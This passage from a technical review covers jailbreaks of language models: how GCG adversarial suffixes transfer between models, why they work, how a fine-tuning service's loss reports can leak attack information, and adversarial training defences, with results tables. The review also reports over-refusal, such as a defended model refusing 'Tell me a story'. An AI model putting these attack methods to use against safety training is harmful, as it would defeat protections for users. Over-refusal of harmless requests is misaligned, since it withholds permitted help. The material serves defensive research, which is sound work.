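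Training a model on the target's answers (distillation) does not always produce suffixes that transfer to the target. Meade and colleagues trained a copy of the base Llama 2 7B on answers from the chat version, then used it as one of 21 sources of suffixes. Even the best source gave almost no transfer to the chat version. The chat version was also hard to attack directly, so distillation may help only when the target is reasonably vulnerable.

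### Do similar models share weaknesses?

Angell and colleagues attribute their result to the similarity of the models' internal representations. To measure this similarity, they ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and used the model's activations to find each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours. Two models count as similar if they mostly agree on which prompts are neighbours. Distillation raised this similarity, from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair.

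They also compared 20 open models, using 33 kinds of jailbreak on 313 harmful requests. For each pair of models, they measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one predicted whether it would work on the other. By this measure, transfer was never weak between similar models, though it was also strong between some dissimilar ones. Most of these jailbreaks were not GCG suffixes, so the comparison is only indirect evidence of how GCG suffixes transfer.

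Similarity cannot explain why transfer is often stronger in one direction, because the measure gives the same value whichever model is the source. Angell and colleagues also averaged transfer over both directions. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 1B worked better on Qwen2.5 3B than suffixes made on Qwen2.5 3B worked on Llama 3.2 1B. The difference in how well the two models resist attack probably matters too.

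The distillation experiment changed both the models' shared training data and the similarity of their representations, so it cannot show which one explains transfer. A better test would compare pairs of models with equally similar representations, where only some pairs include a model trained on the other's outputs. If transfer were equal with and without that training, similar representations would be the better explanation.

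### What happens inside the model

Two other explanations concern how a successful suffix changes the model's activations. The first is that it pushes them away from the refusal direction described earlier. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* measured the size of this push. On Llama 2, a one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplied the odds of success on a new request by about 37, with the other factors at their averages. On Llama 3.2, it multiplied them by about 3.

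This evidence is partly circular, because the researchers measured the push just before the reply, when a model that is about to comply should already look different from one that is about to refuse. They therefore also added a term to GCG's loss to increase the push. With the best setting, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, a small change in the predicted direction.

Ben-Tov and colleagues' explanation is that universal suffixes capture the model's attention. They looked at the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. At each layer, the attention step adds up contributions from all earlier tokens. If Y is the total at the last formatting token and y is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's share is

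(y · Y)/‖Y‖²

The tokens' shares sum to one. When the added text was a GCG suffix, its share was about 1.5 times that of other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the harmful request contributed very little.

They tested whether this flow of information matters by preventing the formatting tokens from attending to the suffix, and almost every attack failed. Many still failed when the researchers also wrote a compliant opening into the reply, so the suffix does more than produce the word "Sure". Copying the attention outputs at these tokens from successful attacks into failed ones made most of the failed attacks succeed.

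Across 350 suffixes on Gemma 2, the rank correlation between the suffix's share in one late-middle layer and the number of requests it worked on was 0.55. The pattern remained when Ben-Tov and colleagues used only cases where the model refused, so this evidence is less circular than the refusal result. They then rewarded attention to the suffix during optimisation. The average percentage of requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2 and from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1, but only from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5.

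They also built a defence that weakens the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the formatting tokens. It cut the success rate of a set of GCG prompts from 60% to between 9% and 24%, and lowered scores on tests of general ability by about two points or less. The prompts were not optimised against the defence, so an adaptive attack might do better.

Eddoubi and colleagues showed with prefix attacks that not every attack needs attention capture. Ben-Tov and colleagues studied transfer only between requests. To extend their explanation to transfer between models, researchers would have to measure the share of attention that suffixes made on one model receive on another, and test whether it predicts success there.

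The attention and refusal explanations may describe two stages of one process. If the suffix draws attention away from the harmful request, the model is less likely to represent the prompt as harmful. Researchers could test this by blocking attention to the suffix and measuring the refusal direction again. If the shift away from refusal disappeared, attention capture would be its cause. If the shift remained but the attack failed, the attack would depend on attention to the suffix for some other reason.

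### From a released model to its fine-tuned descendants

Many companies build products by fine-tuning an openly released model and keeping the new weights private. Under both explanations based on what models have in common, an attack on the released model should often work on models fine-tuned from it. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One Leak Away* by making GCG prompts on several released models and trying them on five fine-tuned versions of each. Prompts made on the model that a version was fine-tuned from consistently transferred better to it than prompts made on unrelated models. Jailbreak images, which otherwise transfer poorly, also worked between nearly identical models.

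Tan, Wen and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the released model's activations. It could predict which prompts that succeeded on the released model would also work on a fine-tuned version, without using that version's weights or activations. Some of what makes a prompt transferable is therefore already present before fine-tuning. The researchers used this finding to build a stronger attack and a defence that reduces transfer with little loss of performance on the fine-tuned model's own task.

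Common ancestry may also explain why transfer within the Qwen3 family was so much better than transfer to GPT-5. Angell and colleagues note that the smaller models in a family are often distilled from a larger one or trained on the same data. A company that fine-tunes an open model can't assume that keeping the fine-tuned weights secret protects the model from gradient attacks.

### Leakage through fine-tuning services

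Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fun-tuning* that attackers can also get information directly from a closed model, by using the training loss its fine-tuning service reports to search for adversarial prompts. They notified Google in November 2024. In April 2025, Google restricted the settings of its Gemini fine-tuning service so that users could no longer match reported losses to individual inputs. Such restrictions also make it harder for ordinary customers to fine-tune their models well, because they use the same settings and loss reports.

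## Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack the model while they train it and update the weights on the inputs that the attack finds. This puts the attack problem from the first section inside the training problem:

min over θ of the average over i of [max over δ in Δ of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)]

The maximum in brackets is the worst-case loss on one example, and training lowers the average of this loss across examples. This is harder for language models because finding the maximum requires a slow search over text, and because a model can defeat every attack by refusing every request. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of over-refusal, which is how often the model refuses harmless requests.

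### One training step

For an image classifier, one step goes as follows:

1. Draw a minibatch and freeze the weights.
2. Run PGD on each image, for ten steps say, to raise the loss.
3. Freeze the altered images, run the model on them, and backpropagate the loss to the weights.
4. Let the optimiser take its usual step.

The attack needs ten forward and backward passes and the weight update needs one, so training takes about 11 times as much computation as usual.

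Take the logistic model from the first section, with weights (2, −1), input (1, 1), correct label 1, and an attacker who can move each coordinate by up to 0.5. The worst input is (0.5, 1.5), where p − y is −0.62. The weight gradient there is −0.62 × (0.5, 1.5) = (−0.31, −0.93), so a step of size 1 gives the weights (2.31, −0.07). The table compares this with a step on the original input and a step on the input found by a weak attacker, who changes only the first coordinate:

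| Input used for the step | New weights | Loss on the original input | Loss on the worst input |
|---|---|---|---|
| No step | (2, −1) | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| Original, (1, 1) | (2.27, −0.73) | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Weak attack, (0.5, 1) | (2.25, −0.50) | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Worst, (0.5, 1.5) | (2.31, −0.07) | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Training on the worst input shrinks the second weight, which the attack had exploited, almost to zero. This does not reduce accuracy when there is only one example. In a real dataset, however, the model may need the second feature to predict other examples correctly, and making it robust then lowers its accuracy.

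### Danskin's theorem

The worst change δ* depends on the weights, so the chain rule gives the worst-case loss φ(θ) a gradient with two terms:

dφ/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂δ)(dδ*/dθ)

The first term is the ordinary weight gradient with the altered input held fixed. The second term accounts for how the attacker would change that input in response to the new weights, and computing it would require differentiating through the whole attack.

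Danskin's theorem allows developers to drop the second term. If δ* lies inside Δ, then ∂L/∂δ is zero, because δ* is a maximum. If δ* lies on the edge, the attacker could raise the loss only by leaving Δ, which is not allowed. In the logistic example, small changes to the weights leave the worst input at (0.5, 1.5), so the second term is zero. Mądry and colleagues use the theorem to justify step 3 above, assuming that the loss is continuously differentiable in the weights.

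Ties for the worst-case input cause trouble because a step that lowers one input's loss can raise another's. Suppose two inputs have losses 1 + θ and 1 − θ, which tie at θ = 0. The worst-case loss is 1 + |θ|, so any step away from θ = 0 raises it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a version of the theorem that covers ties, in which every weighted average of the tied gradients is a valid generalised gradient. Here the equal average is zero, which correctly identifies θ = 0 as the minimum. However, that version requires the loss to be convex in the weights, and a deep network's loss isn't.

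The theorem also requires the true maximum, which PGD can't guarantee finding on a deep network. If the attack finds only a weaker input, the step still lowers the loss at that input. Mądry and colleagues point out that this is progress against a more restricted adversary. But training then minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and that bound can fall while the worst case stays high. After the weak-attack step in the table, the weak attacker would measure a loss of 0.43, but the true worst case is 0.52.

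Another danger is that training favours any weights on which the attack fails, including some that may only obfuscate the gradient. Researchers therefore have to test the finished model with stronger attacks than the one used in training, or with different kinds of attack.

### Perturbing the weights instead

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, has the same min-max form but perturbs the weights:

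min over θ of max over ‖ε‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε, x, y)

SAM approximates the maximum with one step of gradient ascent, ε = ρg/‖g‖₂, where g is the weight gradient. It then computes a second gradient at θ + ε and applies it to the original weights θ, so each step needs two backward passes.

SAM looks for a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm, in the hope that the model will do better on new data. It isn't designed for a threat in which someone perturbs the weights after training. A flat minimum doesn't imply that small changes to the *input* are harmless, so SAM alone is not a defence against adversarial examples. Developers can still use it as the optimiser in step 4 of adversarial training, and the end of this section gives a result for that combination.

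### A stored pool of attacks

GCG is too slow to run from scratch inside the training loop. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) needed 20 minutes on an A100 processor to find one adversarial prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, finding eight new prompts in each of 500 training steps would alone take about 1,300 hours on one A100.

The R2D2 method keeps a pool of 180 prompts. At each training step, it draws eight of them, improves each with five steps of GCG against the current weights, and then trains the model on the results. Every 50 training steps, it resets a random 20% of the pool to keep the prompts varied. At these settings, a prompt gets about 40 GCG steps on average, compared with 500 in a full attack, but each time a prompt is drawn again, GCG continues from the version it optimised against slightly older weights. The whole run took 16 hours on eight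 A100s.

The loss has three parts. For a harmful request, let y be a refusal, ŷ the harmful reply that the attack aims for, and x′ the adversarial prompt:

- the "away" loss, −ln(1 − p(ŷ | x′)), makes the harmful reply less likely
- the "toward" loss, −ln p(y | x′), makes the refusal more likely
- an ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations keeps the model useful.

Danskin's argument applies only to the away loss in this sum. That loss is highest exactly where GCG's token-forcing loss is lowest, so the attack raises the term that training lowers. The attack doesn't necessarily maximise the toward loss, because the prompt that makes ŷ most likely may not be the one that makes the refusal least likely.

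GCG attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 13B, the next most robust model. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and a comparable Mistral model scored 6.5.

The loss of usefulness was larger than this suggests. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that the R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests phrased like those in HarmBench. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The same polite rewording also got it to answer a harmful request. The model had apparently learned to refuse requests for their phrasing as well as their content. Standard knowledge tests had hidden this because they usually omit chat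 formatting, and the model refused much more often with it.

### Attacks on embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced GCG with an attack on the request's embeddings. It adds a vector to each token's embedding, limits the vector's length to ε, and takes ten signed gradient steps to make the harmful reply more likely. One attack needs 20 forward and backward passes, compared with 2,570 for R2D2's five GCG steps.

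They built two training methods on this attack. CAT (continuous adversarial training) uses toward, away and usefulness losses much like R2D2's. CAPO needs no harmless data, because it compares the model with its original version p₀:

h = ln[p(y | x + δ)/p₀(y | x)] − ln[p(ŷ | x + δ)/p₀(ŷ | x)]

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.25, the loss is zero at h = 2, where the odds of the refusal against the harmful reply are e², or about 7.4, times those in the original model without an attack. Raising the odds further would not reduce the loss, which makes the model less likely to learn to refuse everything.

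On Mistral 7B, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%. The model still answered all 40 harmless requests, but its MT-Bench score fell from 6.7 to 5.8. On the smaller Phi-3-mini, CAT reduced the share of harmless requests answered from 97.5% to 65%. CAPO reduced it only to 90%, and GCG and PAIR failed on every harmful request. Fine-tuning with CAPO's loss but without the attack left GCG's success rate almost unchanged, so the improvement came from the attack.

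Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2's training needs 299 times as many passes as CAPO's, and their figures imply about 700 times as many as CAT's. But they assumed 2,000 training steps for R2D2, while Mazeika and colleagues report 500, so the true ratios may be about a quarter as large.

### Attacks on hidden activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations inside the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) reasoned that later layers represent more abstract features than the embeddings do, so attacks there might expose the mechanisms behind harmful behaviour more directly. They ran PGD on the activations at four layers together, with a separate limit on the size of the change at each layer. They perturbed activations only at the prompt's token positions, to elicit a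 specific harmful reply.

They combined this with embedding attacks and ordinary refusal training, which uses the same requests without any attack. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success when the attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
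| Knowledge test (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Refusal training alone produced most of the gain against GCG, and the attacks run during training added more against PAIR. The combined method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer processor hours. Pass counts exaggerate the practical saving, partly because nearly all of GCG's passes are forward passes, which take less compute than backward passes.

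Abbas and Petrova (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that latent adversarial training made Llama 2 7B more robust to the removal of a refusal direction computed on another model, but more vulnerable to the removal of one computed on Llama 2 7B itself. The training seems to have concentrated refusal in fewer directions, which makes it easier to remove.

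*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation needed for latent training. The method trains a small low-rank adjustment to the activations instead of all the weights, and computes the attack on a reduced model that keeps only the most important neurons. The tests covered language models used as classifiers, so they don't measure refusals in conversation.

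### Mixed attacks and harder examples

*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combines text and embedding attacks. For half of the training batches, the method rewrites the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then runs the embedding attack on the rewritten text. The paper compares MixAT with earlier methods on Zephyr 7B, using 40 harmful requests and seven kinds of attack.

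| Training | GCG success | PAIR success | At least one attack succeeds | MT-Bench (of 100) | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 98% | 100% | 61 | 99% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 8% | 78% | 50 | 34% |
| CAT | 5% | 43% | 70% | 56 | 51% |
| Latent | 45% | 85% | 98% | 62 | 93% |
| MixAT | 13% | 0% | 15% | 54 | 74% |
| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 3% | 5% | 8% | 55 | 56% |

The latent adversarial training result comes from a model that Dékány and colleagues trained themselves, and they found the method hard to tune. The Llama 3 model released by the method's developers did much better, with at least one attack succeeding on 40% of requests. MixAT's balance between robustness and helpfulness also depends on the model. On Llama 3, at least one attack succeeded on 90% of requests before MixAT training and 25% after, but the trained model answered only 40% of XSTest prompts. Using GCG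 prompts for just 10% of the training mix increased Zephyr's training time from two hours to 16.

PAIR's success rate against R2D2 is 8% here but 60% in Xhonneux and colleagues' main table. Both evaluations used 40 HarmBench requests, so the attack's settings greatly affect its success rate.

In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) kept the existing attacks and changed how training averages the losses. Their method, WARDEN, weights each adversarial example in proportion to exp(L/T), where L is its loss. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the one with the higher loss gets 88% of the weight at T = 1 and 55% at T = 10. WARDEN adjusts T during training. In effect, it adds a second inner maximisation, over the example weights.

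The gain was largest where the original method had left many weaknesses. On Mistral 7B, adding WARDEN to CAPO cut the average success of four attacks from 44% to 21%. On Llama 3, one version of WARDEN with CAT reduced attack success to zero, but the model answered only 65% of simple harmless requests. Adding WARDEN to MixAT lowered attack success on Llama 3 from 3.1% to 1.3%. The test used only 40 requests, so this is a difference of about three successes across all four attacks and could easily be chance.

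### Does robustness to embedding attacks carry over to text?

Every real prompt is a set of points in embedding space, so a model that withstood all changes to its embeddings would also withstand all text of the same length. No model in these studies is nearly that robust. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the size of the changes, the embedding attack broke every model they had trained.

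On Mistral and Llama 2, CAT let each embedding move by at most 5% of a typical embedding's length. Two perpendicular embeddings of typical length are 141% of that length apart, so no ordinary token swap fits within the limit. A suffix does not fit either, because it adds tokens instead of moving existing embeddings. Training within this limit therefore covers no new text, and any robustness to adversarial text has to come from generalisation.

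CAT makes GCG much less successful without using any GCG prompts, so some generalisation occurs. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated this correlation from only four models, all versions of Gemma 2B.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a theoretical reason. They studied simplified transformers that learn a linear regression from N examples in the prompt, when an attacker changes the last M examples by up to ρ each. Up to constant factors, they bound the error under attack by

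(1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσᵢ⁴/(σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

where σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix and ε is the size of the embedding attack in training. A larger ε lowers the bound, so training on embedding attacks can protect against attacks on the input. The inputs in this model are real numbers, however, so the proof avoids the gap between tokens that makes the question hard for text. A lower upper bound also doesn't guarantee a lower error.

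The bound suggests avoiding very large and very small singular values, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on the variance of the singular values to CAT. On Mistral 7B, CAT without the penalty cut GCG's success rate from 75% to 7%, but the model's win rate against an older reference model fell from 91% to 16%. With the penalty, GCG succeeded 8% of the time and the win rate was 29%. On Llama 3.1, the win rate was lower with the penalty (30%) than without it (46%). Fu and Wang also gave the adversarial loss a smaller weight in the penalised version (0.1 instead of 0.5), and this change alone might explain the higher win rate on Mistral.

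In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report the most demanding test. They attacked Llama 3 8B with prompts written by a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text and so can write a plausible prompt for a given harmful answer. They also used best-of-N, which tries many random alterations of a request.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts | At least one attack succeeds | XSTest answered |
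|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| MixAT with GCG prompts | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Diffusion prompts, no embedding attack | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| Diffusion prompts and embedding attack (DAT) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

The assumption therefore holds for GCG and for random alterations of a request, but fails for natural prompts unlike those in the training data. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues explain this by separating two errors: missing the worst point near each training prompt, and training on prompts that cover too little of what people might write. An attack inside the training loop addresses only the first. Their method, DAT, addresses both by running CAT on 1,600 prompts written by a diffusion model. Without the embedding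 attacks, best-of-N still succeeded 88% of the time, so varied prompts alone are not enough.

DAT's 32% is favourable because the diffusion attack uses the same technique that produced DAT's training prompts. An attacker with a different way of writing natural prompts might do better. DAT also did not reduce over-refusal compared with CAT.

### Fixed attacks and attacks inside the loop

Developers can also generate adversarial prompts once, before training, and fine-tune the model to refuse them. This takes much less compute, but the inner maximum is out of date after the first few updates, because the prompts were the worst case for the original weights. Dékány and colleagues measured the difference by generating all of MixAT's attacks on the original model. The share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3.

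After training on a fixed set of adversarial prompts, a developer can claim that the model refuses those prompts and, if held-out tests support it, similar ones. The model may still fail when an attacker searches again on the finished version, as many of the published defences described earlier did. Running the attack during training supports a stronger claim, that a particular attack with a given budget found little to exploit as the weights changed. This claim still doesn't cover other kinds of attack, as the diffusion prompts showed, or a longer search by the same attack.

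Some methods reuse existing prompts but still compute part of the attack during training. R2D2 carries old prompts forward and keeps updating them, while DAT fixes its text in advance and computes only the embedding attack inside the loop. DAT's claimed robustness to changes in wording therefore depends on how well the fixed text covers possible wordings, and only its claimed robustness to small changes in the embeddings comes from solving the inner optimisation problem.

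### The optimiser's effect on robustness

In May 2026, Yan and colleagues tested whether the choice of optimiser in the outer problem affects robustness. They trained image classifiers with SGD, Muon and AdamW. For the results below, each minibatch used either the infinity norm or the sum of absolute changes as its limit, and Auto-PGD supplied the attack. An image counts as robustly classified only if the model withstands attacks under both of these norms and the Euclidean norm. Each cell gives robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, then at the end of training:

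| Model and dataset | SGD | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 40.4%, 35.1% | 39.3%, 37.8% | 36.5%, 32.4% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 37.7%, 31.4% | 37.9%, 37.1% | 37.2%, 35.0% |
| WideResNet-34-20, CIFAR-10 | 36.5%, 33.3% | 39.2%, 11.1% | 34.7%, 34.6% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 29.6%, 24.8% | 27.0%, 19.2% | 12.0%, 13.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20.2%, 7.8% | 16.2%, 2.5% | 2.5%, 6.4% |

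AdamW was the weakest at the best checkpoint in every row, but whether SGD or Muon did better depends on the model and on when training stops. On PreActResNet-18, SGD's 1.1-point lead is within the margin of error for 10,000 test images, and Muon was ahead at the end of training. Robustness often fell late in training (robust overfitting), so developers need to stop early with any of these optimisers. Yan and colleagues attribute Muon's deficit on ImageNet partly to insufficient tuning.

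Their theoretical argument for Muon is that the sensitivity of a network's output to its input is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms, and Muon with weight decay keeps those norms bounded. With their weight decay of 0.0005, however, the bound is about 2,000 per layer, or four million for two layers, so they present it as a limit on unstable growth during training rather than a useful guarantee of robustness.

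SAM did better than Muon on WideResNet-34-10, with 40.6% at the best checkpoint and 40.5% at the end. In one comparison, SAM took only 12% longer to train, because most of the computation goes to the attack and SAM doubles only the weight update.

These results all come from image classifiers and may not apply to language models. Xhonneux and colleagues and Fu and Wang both used AdamW, but they fine-tuned small sets of added weights on models that already worked, whereas Yan and colleagues trained their classifiers for 100 epochs. One of Fu and Wang's results suggests that the optimiser can matter for language models too. They varied the weight of their singular-value penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 with little consistent effect, and suspect that AdamW's rescaling of the gradient cancelled the change. This is plausible for the embedding weights if the penalty dominates their gradient.
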